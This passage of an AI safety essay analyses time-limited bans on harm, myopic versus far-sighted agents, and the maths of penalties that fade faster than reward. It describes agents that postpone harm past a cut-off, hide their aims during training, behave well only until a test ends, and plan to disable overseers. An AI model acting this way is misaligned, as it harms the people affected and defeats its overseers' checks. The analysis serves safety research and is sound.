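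Shortening an agent's horizon can therefore make it more dangerous before it makes it safer. An agent with good goals and an unlimited horizon would look after the soil and the reservoir indefinitely. If designers cut its horizon to ten years and then to one, it would use up more and more of the farm to make a shorter period prosperous. Its behaviour would improve again only once the horizon was too short for it to do much damage, and for a very capable agent, even a few seconds might be long enough. If the agent's goals were bad, a shorter horizon could help from the start, because it would leave less time to gain and use power.

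### A chain of one-day agents

A firm that wants profits next year might still run a trading agent that counts only one day's profit, starting a new copy every morning. If each copy spent part of its day setting up good trades for the next copy, every copy except the first could start with an advantage. Together, the copies could carry out plans that no single copy had a motive to finish, including plans to gain influence.

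Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, describes a simple version of this situation. Each day's agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, the agents earn a total of 100 units if they always take and 990 if they always give.

The argument against such cooperation is that today's agent counts only today's reward. Yesterday's agent has already stopped and can't take back its gift, so today's agent can keep the 10 units, take 1 more, and leave nothing for tomorrow. Since this is true every day, no agent has a reason to give.

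An agent can behave this way without reasoning about tomorrow. Suppose the firm tries out many trading policies for 100 days each and keeps the one with the highest average daily profit. A policy of always giving averages 9.9 units a day, and a policy of always taking averages 1. The firm would select the giving policy even though it measures profit one day at a time. The selection process therefore favours taking if it compares actions within a day, but giving if it compares policies over many days. The firm could also break the link between days by using a different kind of agent each day, but it would lose the gains from cooperation.

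Carlsmith reports experiments on this problem from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a method that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, learned to take. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, sometimes learned to give about 90 per cent of the time, though only with certain settings. Carlsmith suggests that an agent that has been giving often tends to receive gifts on the days it gives, so it attributes the reward to its own giving. He isn't sure that policy gradients always avoid this mistake, because an unexpected gift might reinforce whatever the agent did that day.

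Agents might also cooperate because they reason alike. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now and takes 10 from its successor. An agent may conclude that its nearly identical predecessor made the same choice it is about to make. If both press, it ends up with −9, and if neither does, it ends up with 0, so it doesn't press. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause would press, because its predecessor has already acted. According to *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 post on how AI systems might acquire longer aims, myopic training should also favour pressing, because refraining lowers the reward in the current episode. But this pressure ends when training does, so it would not correct a deployed agent that reasons from its similarity to its predecessor.

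Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. In another version of the game in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gives 1 unit now but takes a total of 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on won't press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it comes after step 1,000, because its expected loss is then greater than the 1 unit it would gain. No other agent has to cooperate, and the agent still cares only about its own step.

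### Goals within and beyond the episode

So far we have assumed that the agent's objective ends where the designers intended, but training may not produce such an agent. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that people often treat as the same. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers have chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly punishes the agent for ignoring the action's results. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because later events can't affect training.

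Training can push an agent to optimise over a longer period than its designers think of as an episode. Designers might treat each next-word prediction as one episode, but the usual training of language models also rewards internal processing that helps predict later words. Designers have to examine and test the training method to find out how far ahead it pushes the agent to optimise.

Even when designers have identified the incentivised episode correctly, the agent's goal may extend past it. If training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the agent might learn to want as many coins as possible either in those ten minutes or over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, and training penalises the longer one only if it leads the agent to give up coins within the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has had only a few billion years to act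 but has produced some people who try to influence events trillions of years away.

The boundary isn't always clear. An agent whose goal covers all time might earn more reward within the ten minutes, because the simpler goal leaves more of its capacity free for collecting coins. Training would then push towards that goal, even though nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects training. Carlsmith still counts such a goal as beyond the episode, but admits that a precise definition is difficult.

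### How training can produce longer goals

*Non-myopia stories* lists simplicity as one of six routes to non-myopia, using the example of an AI that earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. A goal of collecting stamps indefinitely is simpler than a goal of collecting them until 11:59 tonight, because it doesn't need a time limit. It's hard to say whether this matters in a real system. Carlsmith considers a related appeal to simplicity and isn't convinced that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

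Another route is a second layer of selection. In the post's example, developers train 100 stamp collectors at once and adjust each of them every ten days. Every fifty days, they replace the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. An agent that gives up stamps early to collect more later can do well under this selection, even though the ten-day adjustments don't reward it for looking further ahead. Krueger and colleagues observed this kind of effect in experiments. Engineers may also unintentionally create a weaker version when they try several training methods and keep the best one.

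An immediate reward can also depend on a prediction about the distant future. If a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract, an agent can score well by making the same prediction and choosing features accordingly. It then plans for growth that would occur long after the episode ends, much as an agent trained with MONA can acquire foresight from its overseer's approval. A language model could also copy the long-term aims of a person it is imitating, such as an entrepreneur whose business decisions a user asks it to simulate.

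According to the post, a further argument comes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Suppose training rewards stamps of any colour, but the stamp collector cares only about blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and earns less reward. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to collect every colour during training, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can pursue blue stamps later. Training could therefore increase the collector's reward by extending its horizon, and might do so if that is easier than correcting its preference for blue. This is one way a short-horizon reward could produce an agent that hides its aims.

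The remaining route is the cooperation between similar agents described above. A reader of the post thought simplicity was the most likely of the six routes and this kind of cooperation the least likely, and the post's author found the ranking reasonable. The published experiments cover only the extra layer of selection and Q-learning, and they used simple agents. Another reader doubted that such training would produce a stamp maximiser, and expected it to produce a collection of habits that had earned stamps in the past. But habits can also have long-term effects, as the policy of always giving does in the chain of agents.

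Developers may also try to create long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over a year can't wait a year for the result of every training episode. Carlsmith expects that developers would instead reward behaviour that looks likely to bring long-term profit, and hope that the AI comes to pursue that profit as a goal. But people can only roughly judge which behaviour will bring long-term profit, and they may not be able to tell an AI that wants the company to succeed from one that would also do serious damage to others along the way. The online discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* raises the possibility that developers might move to longer horizons if an AI tampers with short-term measures of success.

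Preventing late harm can require concern for the distant future. Carlsmith points out that a laboratory that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The training might use only short conversations, but a model that cared about nothing after the conversation would have no reason of its own to refuse.

He nevertheless thinks short-term agents could do much of the work people want from long-term ones. For example, someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year could ask an AI for one step at a time and reward each good suggestion, much as a MONA overseer does, provided the AI can't seize control of its reward. He worries that someone could easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner, and that companies may prefer to train long-term agents anyway.

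### The same failures under a time-limited ban

A far-sighted agent under a time-limited ban wouldn't sell the reservoir for 1 unit or clamp the pipe, because next season's crop and the pump house both count towards its goal. Only a myopic agent fails in these ways. A longer horizon also makes the agent more careful with its own resources when they are scarce, as the ten-round coin game shows. But it is only careful with things that affect its goal. Either agent might skimp on damp-proofing as the builder did, because mould in someone else's house doesn't lower its reward. The far-sighted agent might do the damp-proofing properly if it expected to need a good reputation with later buyers.

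The horizon effect can occur in both designs because it comes from limited foresight. A far-sighted agent whose search stops too early could give up something useful to delay a forbidden harm past the end of its search, even though the harm would still happen before the constraint's cut-off.

Unintended long-term goals are a risk only for the myopic design, since a far-sighted agent has long-term goals from the start. The risk is especially serious if designers combine a myopic objective with a time-limited ban and set both to end on the same day, so that the ban covers every result the objective counts. If training produces an agent that also counts results after that day, the designers have accidentally built a far-sighted agent under a ban that doesn't cover the later period.

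## Why a far-sighted agent plans around a time-limited ban on harm

A ban on harm that ends after ten years leaves a far-sighted agent free to cause harm in year eleven, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to. In the farm example, the cellar flooded after the ban had ended only because water takes time to seep through soil. The argument that an agent would deliberately postpone harm has five premises:

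1. The agent's goal counts results that come after the cut-off.
2. Some harmful plan serves that goal better than any harmless plan does.
3. The agent can postpone the harm until after the cut-off, and waiting costs it less than giving up the harmful plan would.
4. The agent can foresee and influence events that far ahead.
5. Nothing counts against the agent for preparing the harm before the cut-off.

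If all five are true, the agent will prefer postponing the harm to abstaining from it. The ban rules out the original harmful plan but not the postponed version, which the agent still values more than the best harmless plan. Postponing the harm never breaks the ban, and the agent doesn't need to be hostile to the people it harms or want to defeat the ban.

### A mine under a ten-year ban

Suppose an agent runs a mining company that can afford only one new project. The agent's goal has no end date, and its discount factor is 0.97 a year, so a payoff of 100 units in year t is worth 100 × 0.97^t today. Its designers have forbidden it to cause harm before the end of year 10.

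Plan A is to mine an ordinary seam, which harms nobody. Plan B is to mine a richer seam straight away and dump the waste in a river, which poisons a town's water. Plan C is to leave the rich seam untouched until year 12, then mine it and dump the waste in the river.

| Plan | Payoff | Harm | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 in year 3 | None | 54.8 |
| B | 100 in year 3 | Year 3 | 91.3 |
| C | 100 in year 12 | Year 12 | 69.4 |

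Without a ban, the agent would choose B. The ban rules out B, so the agent chooses C. Compared with B, the agent loses 21.9 units by waiting and would lose 36.5 by giving up the rich seam. The difference, 14.6 units, is the most it would sacrifice today to make the delay possible, for example by extending its lease on the seam. The ban delays the poisoning of the town's water by nine years but doesn't prevent it.

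The agent prefers C to A only if it is patient enough, because C's reward is larger but comes nine years later. It chooses C when 100γ^12 is greater than 60γ^3. This requires γ^9 to be above 0.6, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.945. If γ is 0.94, A is worth 49.8 and C only 47.6, so the agent mines the ordinary seam.

The length of the delay also matters. If the agent couldn't mine the rich seam until year 19, the payoff would be worth 56.1 today, still more than A. If it had to wait until year 20, the payoff would be worth only 54.4, and the agent would choose A.

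Harm is less attractive in this example than it might otherwise be because the company can afford only one project. If it could afford both, the agent would mine the ordinary seam in year 3 and the rich one in year 12, for a total of 124.1. C would then only need to be worth more than it costs. Even an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the later payoff at about 7 units, so it would poison the river if the preparation cost less than that.

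### An agent whose goal ends with the ban

Now suppose a second agent has the same ban and discount factor, but outcomes after year 10 don't count toward its goal. Plan C is worth nothing to this agent, so it chooses A. An AI's utility function measures how well an outcome meets its goal. *Can time preferences make AI safe* similarly proposes making this function drop to zero at a fixed time, to remove the motive for long-term manipulation and deception.

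But some harmful plans pay off early. In plan D, the company mines the rich seam straight away and stores the waste behind a cheap dam, which will fail in year 12 and poison the river. The dam costs 20 units, so the plan pays 80 in year 3, which is worth 73.0 today. The ban allows D because the harm comes after year 10, and both agents count the payoff, so both choose D. Ending the goal at the cut-off therefore removes the motive for late-benefit harm, such as C, but not for early-benefit harm, such as D.

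Both agents have an incentive to move the harm past year 10, even the one with no interest in anything after that date. Both are indifferent to the poisoned water itself. Without the ban, neither would build the dam, because it costs 20 units and only changes when the town loses its water. Under the ban, that timing determines whether an agent may use the rich seam at all. The agent with the shorter goal would spend up to 40 units on the dam in year 3, since the rich seam would still yield at least as much as the ordinary one after that expense. The far-sighted agent would spend only up to 24, because it could instead choose C, which is worth 76 units in year 3.

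In some cases, the agent with the shorter goal is more dangerous. Suppose the company would have to pay 30 units in compensation in year 12 for poisoning the town. That is worth 20.8 today, which lowers the far-sighted agent's value for D to 52.2 and for C to 48.6, so that agent now prefers A. The agent with the shorter goal still chooses D, because it ignores compensation paid after year 10.

Trade can also turn late-benefit harm into early-benefit harm. Suppose another mining company plans without a time limit and also discounts by 0.97 a year. In year 3, it would value a payoff of 100 units in year 12 at 76. It could offer our agent 70 units in year 3 to secure the rich seam and prepare it for mining and dumping in year 12. Suppose also that our agent couldn't build the dam for plan D, and that its goal ended at year 10, so the later payoff was worth nothing to it. It would still accept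 the offer, because 70 is more than the 60 it could earn from plan A.

Shortening the goal's time horizon also has a drawback even when it works as intended, because the agent ignores harmless projects whose benefits come too late. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists myopia among several ways to stop advanced agents from seizing control of their reward, but says these solutions appear to unavoidably make systems less capable.

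### The nearest unblocked strategy

Plan C differs from plan B only in its date. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a more general version of this problem. Suppose a system's search for good plans finds plan X, and its programmers add a rule that excludes X. The search may then find X′, a very similar plan that narrowly avoids the rule and is attractive for the same reason.

Arbital describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 units for any event in which it does so. It then considers cocaine, and after they ban the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. As they add more patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and running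 an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. When they penalize persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to taking out the garbage. But once it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Something similar happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat that helped design fleets for a naval war game. The rules allowed damaged warships to swap places with fuel ships at the rear, which players had done only in desperation. Eurisko's fleet used warships as fuel ships, which made these swaps very powerful. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow the swaps, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

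Arbital states three preconditions for the problem:

- The system chooses plans for their consequences, or uses some other search that could find X′ for the same reason it found X.
- The domain is too complicated for people to be sure they have described every relevant alternative to X. In tic-tac-toe, they could check every square and confirm that no other square does the same job as the centre.
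- The system doesn't have a complete specification of what people value in that domain. A chess program does have one, because the rules define exactly which final positions are wins.

A time-limited ban can cause the same problem with only the first of these. The programmers in Arbital's story didn't think of cocaine when they banned heroin, but designers who set a cut-off choose when harm becomes permissible, so the agent needs only a way to wait until then. A complete definition of harm wouldn't help, because the rule could correctly classify the poisoning in year 12 as harm and still allow it because it falls after the cut-off.

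A reader commenting on the Arbital article agrees with much of this reasoning but doubts that anyone will build an AI to maximise one thing and then exclude bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the design looks "totally doomed". The reader expects researchers to build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal, such as agents that act on people's approval. The author replies that these agents would probably also maximise something once somebody worked out the details.

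This disagreement also matters for time-limited bans. The mining agent applies its designers' rule exactly as written, but an agent that learned its rule from examples might not learn the date. Suppose every example of forbidden harm occurred within a year or two of the action that caused it. The agent might learn to avoid harm in general, which would make it safer than the designers' rule required. Or it might learn to avoid only harm that people notice quickly, which could give it a reason to delay harm even though nobody gave it a cut-off.

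### Long-term planning agents

In the mining example, the harm is useful because of how the company disposes of its waste, but there is a more general argument that harm would be useful to many far-sighted agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn that an advanced AI that aims to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove humans from control if they will withhold reward at some point. They extend this concern to long-term planning agents in general and propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable ones.

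Michael Cohen, who also helped design BoMAI, explained the argument on the Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024. The host, Jakub Kraus, gave the paper's definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen said that a very advanced reinforcement learner is likely to be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. The chance that somebody will interfere never falls to zero, so the agent can always reduce it further by using more energy.

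If Cohen is right, a ban on harm before year 10 would leave many far-sighted agents with a reason to cause harm afterwards. An agent might gain nothing from polluting a river but still benefit from disabling the people who could switch it off. The ban would stop the agent from attacking them in year 3, but not from spending the next seven years making itself hard to replace and then attacking them in year 11.

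Cohen added that a long-term planning agent is not harmful by definition. In theory, some would be "magnificent", but researchers don't yet know how to make one that could escape human control but wouldn't. The argument about threats also depends on the agent having a realistic chance of success. An agent that expected to lose any conflict with its overseers would gain more reward by cooperating.

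The same interview describes a problem with safety tests that also applies to time-limited bans. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, because its developers will deploy it only if it passes. Ten years without harm under a ten-year ban would tell us little about what an agent will do in year 11, because an agent that would never cause harm and one that was waiting for the ban to end could both have perfect records.

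### How the premises could fail

Giving an agent good harmless options can remove its reason to wait for the ban to end. If the ordinary seam yielded 77 units in year 3 instead of 60, A would be worth 70.3 today, and the agent would prefer it to C. This works less well if the agent can carry out both the harmless and the harmful project, because the harmful one then only has to add something to what the agent already gets.

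Other opportunities to benefit from harm don't last. A rival might buy the rich seam in year 5, or the price of the metal might collapse. Some harms are useful only at a particular moment, such as sabotaging a competitor just before a customer awards a contract. If the opportunity will be gone before the ban ends, the ban prevents the harm rather than just delaying it.

Distant plans are also uncertain. If C could fail and earn nothing, the agent prefers it to A only when its chance of success is above about 79 per cent. A 2 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers the plan and stops it would be enough to make the agent prefer A, because the plan would have only a 78 per cent chance of surviving twelve years. But if the rich seam paid 300 units, a 27 per cent chance of success would be enough for the agent to prefer C. Uncertainty therefore protects people best when the harmful plan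 is only a little better for the agent than the harmless one.

A far-sighted agent can also wait for its chances to improve. *Impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia* proposes a way to test a limit on how much an AI may change the world. The AI normally earns a reward between 0 and 1, but it would earn a much larger reward, R, for blowing up the moon. It earns nothing if its measured impact reaches 1. If the AI can fool the measurement but must act within a few steps, it will try the first plan with a chance of success greater than 1/R. When R is 1,000, that threshold is one in a thousand, so its first attempt will probably fail and reveal the flaw in the measurement. A more far-sighted AI might wait for a plan that is more likely to succeed.

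The mining agent could do the same. If C had a 70 per cent chance of success in year 12, it would be worth 48.6 and the agent would reject it. If waiting until year 15 increased the chance to 95 per cent, C would be worth 60.2, more than A. Observers would then see no harm in the first years after the ban ended, even though the agent was still planning it.

People might also renew the ban. Suppose that an agent that gives up A to keep the rich seam can do nothing else if the ban is renewed in year 10. It will give up A only if it thinks the ban has at least a 79 per cent chance of ending. If it could still mine the ordinary seam after a renewal and earn 60 units in year 13, it would need only about a 50 per cent chance.

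The possibility of renewal also gives the agent a reason to influence whether the ban is renewed. In the second case, each ten-percentage-point reduction in the chance of renewal is worth 2.9 units today. The agent might lobby against renewal, or keep a spotless record so that a ban seems unnecessary. Neither strategy is likely to count as causing harm before year 10.

### Counting the preparation

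The mining agent can extend its lease, lobby and build a weak dam without breaking the ban, because the ban depends only on when harm occurs. Designers could try to count these preparations too, but research on impact penalties suggests this is difficult. An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world, usually compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If an agent lights a slow fuse, the world looks almost the same a moment later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that comparing only the current states misses an action's delayed effects.

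In an example from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), people will switch an agent off unless it disables its off-switch during the first two steps. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to stay switched on, compared with doing nothing for one step. But if the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. Disabling it immediately therefore seems to make little difference, and the penalty is only 1. Comparing the action with being switched off would give a penalty of 1/(1−γ), or about 33 when γ is 0.97.

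The paper suggests using a model to simulate what happens over more steps. In one common version, the simulated agent takes the action being considered and then does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that this can make an action look worse than it is. For example, if the action is a jump, the simulated agent can't plan its landing.

The same method can also underestimate the harm that a preparation leads to. Suppose the mining agent extends its lease and will use the extension to dump waste in year 12. The simulation would find no harm in the extension, because it assumes the agent does nothing afterward. The dam is easier to catch because it will fail without any further action, so the simulation would detect the failure if it ran for long enough. To count preparations like the lease extension, designers would have to predict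 what the agent will do later.

Even a simulation that includes the agent's later actions has to end at some point, and the agent could delay harm until after that point. This is the same tactic as "impact shunting", researchers' term for delaying an effect until after the period that a penalty covers.

### Does the agent aim for the cut-off?

The mining example supports two claims. The weaker one is that, among the harmful plans a ban allows, the agent does best with those that cause harm soon after the ban ends. The rich seam is worth 71.5 today if the agent mines it in year 11, 69.4 in year 12 and 67.3 in year 13, so the agent loses a little by waiting longer than it has to. This claim assumes only that the agent discounts future value and can choose when to act. It doesn't imply that the agent will cause harm, since a harmless plan might be worth more to it.

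Even the weak claim has exceptions. An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer year 11 to year 30 if the payoff is the same, and better odds can make waiting worthwhile. If the date of the harm is uncertain, the agent may also aim for a later year to be safe. A dam that will probably fail in year 11 might fail in year 9, and the ban may not allow that much risk.

The strong claim is that the agent changes its plans or spends resources to move harm past the cut-off. This claim requires all five premises. The lease extension and the dam would both be evidence for it, because the agent gains from them only by moving harm past year 10. The farm's agent did nothing comparable, since it opened the same valves on the same day as it would have without a ban.

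One way to test the strong claim is to change the cut-off and see whether the harm moves with it. With a 15-year ban instead of a 10-year one, the mining agent would have switched to A if C had been the only way to postpone the harm. If it could have kept the rich seam for longer, it would have moved the harm to year 16 or 17, because even in year 17 the payoff would be worth 59.6, more than A. With a 25-year ban, no delay would have been worthwhile, and the agent would have mined the ordinary seam.

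An agent could pass or fail this test without reasoning about the cut-off as an opportunity. It might generate many plans, discard the ones that break the rule, and choose the best of the rest. Someone inspecting its reasoning might then find no intention to get around the ban, even though the date of the harm changed whenever the designers changed the cut-off.

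## What happens mathematically when the objective outlasts the constraint

The mining agent chose the delayed plan, C, because of the particular payoffs and dates in that example. Mathematicians have proved a more general result for a closely related case, in which the penalty for harm fades gradually instead of stopping on a fixed date. If the penalty fades faster than the agent's reward, then after some point the penalty can no longer outweigh any gain to the agent.

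### Two discount factors in one objective

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. The rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

If a single discount factor applies to every reward, the agent has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, whatever the date. Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, studied agents that maximise a sum of rewards, each with its own discount factor. They had investments and projects of different lengths in mind, but one term could equally be an AI agent's reward and another a penalty for causing harm. Sauté RL, a method for training agents under safety constraints,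 already uses separate discount factors for reward and cost, according to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

Suppose the numbers of states and actions are finite. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that, after some finite time, every optimal policy takes only actions that would be optimal if the slowest-fading term were the only one. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student project that Shwartz supervised, outlines the proof and gives a time by which the change must have happened:

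N₁ = the smallest n for which ε₁ > (γ₂/γ₁)^n × D₂ + … + (γ_K/γ₁)^n × D_K

The K terms are numbered from the slowest-fading to the fastest, and γ_k is the discount factor of term k. D_k, the amount at stake in term k, is the largest gap, from any single starting state, between the highest and lowest totals the agent could get from that term. ε₁ is the least the agent can lose on the first term by taking one action that isn't optimal for that term and then acting optimally.

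A mistake at step n lowers the first term by at least γ₁^n × ε₁. Whatever the agent does from then on, it can raise each other term k by at most γ_k^n × D_k. Since every ratio γ_k/γ₁ is below 1, (γ_k/γ₁)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the gains on the other terms can't make up for the loss on the first.

If two actions are equally good for the slowest-fading term, the next slowest determines the choice at every later date. An agent will therefore keep avoiding harm, however small the penalty becomes, if a harmless action serves its goal exactly as well as the harmful one. But if the harmful action is even slightly better for the goal, N₁ is finite, though it may be very large because ε₁ is small.

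### A harmful act with a fading penalty

Suppose that at each step, starting from step 0, an agent either harms someone or refrains. Harm gains it 1 unit, with a discount factor of 0.99, and brings a penalty of 50 units, with a discount factor of 0.90. Nothing else ever changes, so there is only one state. Causing harm at step n adds this much to the agent's total:

0.99^n − 50 × 0.90^n

Because 0.99/0.90 is 1.1, the result is positive when 1.1^n exceeds 50. This value is about 49.8 at step 41 and 54.8 at step 42, so the agent refrains through step 41 and causes harm at every step from 42 onwards. Valued at step 0, this plan brings 65.6 units of reward and 6.0 of penalty, for a net gain of 59.6. Causing harm from the beginning would have brought 100 units of reward and 500 of penalty.

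The general formula gives a later step for the switch. Refraining once costs the agent 1 unit on the slow-fading term, so ε₁ is 1. The total penalty can be anything from 0 to 500, so D₂ is 500. The first step at which 1.1^n exceeds 500 is step 66, so the formula guarantees that the agent will have switched by then. This bound is later than necessary because the formula also covers models in which a single action decides whether the agent incurs the entire later penalty, while in this example refraining for one step avoids only that step's penalty of 50.

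A larger penalty delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 steps, so with a penalty of 5,000 the agent starts at step 90. Bringing the discount factors closer together has a stronger effect. With a penalty fifty times the gain, the agent would wait until step 386 if the penalty's factor were 0.98. If both factors were 0.99, it would never cause harm, because the penalty would outweigh the gain at every step. If the penalty fades more slowly than the gain, the agent can cause harm at first and then stop. For example, an agent with a gain of 50 discounted at 0.90 and a penalty of 1 discounted at 0.99 causes harm only from step 0 to step 41.

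Carmon works out what the agent does before its policy settles down by starting at that point and working backwards, so the earlier actions take the later harm into account. Suppose the agent could cause harm only if it bought some equipment at step 0. It would pay up to 59.6 units for the equipment, even though it wouldn't use it until step 42, much as the mining agent would pay to extend its lease.

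### Counting from a fixed start

An agent needs to know the date to behave like this. Feinberg and Shwartz show that policies that ignore the date can fall short of the best total by a fixed amount, even if they choose actions at random. In the example, causing harm with the same probability p at every step is worth −400p, so an agent that doesn't know the date does best by never causing harm, which earns 0. An agent that knows the date earns 59.6.

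The agent must also discount each objective from a fixed start time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play brings 0.5 units a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00 and always playing 1.00, but playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today. If it restarts the discounting tomorrow, it faces the same choice and plays again. Repeating this every day leads it to always play, the plan it valued least of the three.

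The harmful agent would also put off its switch forever if its weights restarted at every step. Harm now would always be worth 1 − 50 = −49, and harm in 42 steps would always look worthwhile. The agent might still do damage if it could commit itself, for instance by building a machine that would start causing harm in 42 steps and that nobody, including the agent, could stop.

Pitis proves that, under some standard conditions for rational choice, an agent can't consistently combine objectives with different discount factors unless its rewards depend on more than the current state and action. In the harm example, it is enough for the rewards to also depend on how much time has passed. The remaining calculations here assume a fixed start.

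### A budget for harm

Designers can limit total harm instead of penalising each harmful act. Suppose each act still counts as 50 units of harm, with the same discount factor of 0.90, but the only limit on harm is that its expected discounted total must be at most 1.

The agent gets the most reward for its budget by causing harm late. A harmful act at step 0 brings 1 unit of reward for 50 units of budget, and one at step n brings 1.1^n times as much reward per unit of budget. The agent therefore gives priority to later harm and adds earlier steps until the budget runs out. Harm at every step from n onwards uses 500 × 0.90^n units, which is 1.109 for n = 58 and 0.998 for n = 59. With a budget of 1, the agent can cause harm at every step from 59 onwards and have about 0.0017 left. A harmful act at step 58 would use 0.111, so the agent uses the remainder by causing harm at that step with a probability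 of 1.5 per cent.

At step 0, the same budget would have allowed only a 2 per cent chance of a single harmful act. If the agent waits until step 59, the budget allows harm at every step from then on, and the agent's reward is worth 55.3 units. If harm had the same discount factor as reward, 0.99, the budget would bring the agent 0.02 units no matter when it was used.

Leaving the harm undiscounted would change the timing. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* uses an undiscounted running total of harm in its own method. With an undiscounted limit of 100, the agent in this example would cause harm at steps 0 and 1 and then stop, because waiting would reduce its reward without reducing how much the harm counts toward the limit.

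Feinberg and Shwartz treat such limits in a separate 1995 paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*. They prove that if at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step and from then on always takes the same action in the same state. Before that step it may randomise, but this adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. The agent here has one constraint, the harm budget, and adds one extra action, at step 58. Their 1999 paper, *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors*, gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost while keeping another within a limit.

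A budget and a penalty are connected by a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price for using the budget. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of [ J_r − λ × (J_c − d) ]

J_r is the expected discounted reward, J_c the expected discounted harm, and d the budget. For a given λ, the agent maximises reward minus λ times harm, as it would under a penalty. If the J_c of its best policy exceeds d, λ was too low.

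With a budget of 1, the agent randomises at step 58, so λ must make it indifferent there. This gives λ = 1.1^58/50, or about 5.03, so each harmful act carries a penalty of 50 × 5.03, or about 252 units. The original penalty of 50 corresponds to λ = 1 and leads to a discounted harm of 5.99, so the agent acts as it would under a budget of 5.99. The table gives the equivalent penalties for several other budgets.

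| Budget for discounted harm | Harm at every step from | Equivalent penalty per harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Step 38 | About 34 |
| 1 | Step 59 | About 252 |
| 0.1 | Step 81 | About 2,050 |
| 0.01 | Step 103 | About 16,700 |
| 0 | Never | No finite penalty |

### A budget of exactly zero

Making the budget ten times smaller delays the harm by about 22 steps, but reducing it to zero prevents the harm. The weight 0.90^n is about 10^−23 at step 500 but never reaches zero, so any chance of harm at any step would exceed a budget of zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses the same fact to train agents under strict safety rules. Because harm can't be negative, an agent whose expected discounted harm is zero has no chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

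A finite penalty of any size doesn't have this effect, because 1.1^n eventually exceeds it and the agent starts causing harm. The 1994 theorem therefore can't simply be extended to constrained problems. It would imply that the agent settles on harm, which is optimal for the slowest-fading term, but under a budget of zero the agent settles on refraining forever. The 1995 theorem is consistent with that result, because it establishes that the agent can settle on a fixed policy but not which term that policy must favour.

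A far-sighted agent can therefore exploit a constraint in two ways. With a hard cut-off, the weight of harm falls to zero, so even a budget of zero permits harm from that date. With a fading weight, the agent needs some tolerance to exploit, but any amount above zero is enough. If designers instead limited the undiscounted chance that the agent ever caused harm to 2 per cent, it would gain nothing by waiting, because a 2 per cent chance of harm would use the whole allowance at any date.

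Designers have practical reasons to allow some tolerance for harm. D'Alessandro argued that an AI forbidden to take any risk of harm might be unable to act. Wagner and colleagues report that most safe reinforcement learning research sets the limit on harm above zero, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks. They consider this reasonable for harms such as machine wear, but not for collisions with people.

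Training may also fail to reach zero harm even when the constraint requires it. Wagner and colleagues prove that their idealised training method reaches zero harm in finite models whenever a policy with zero harm exists. For the approximation they run, they prove only that small enough steps reduce harm, and their experiments achieved high safety but did not guarantee zero harm. If a training method gave less weight to later harm and left a small amount of harm uncorrected, late harm would be the hardest kind for it to detect.

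### A required task that never comes due

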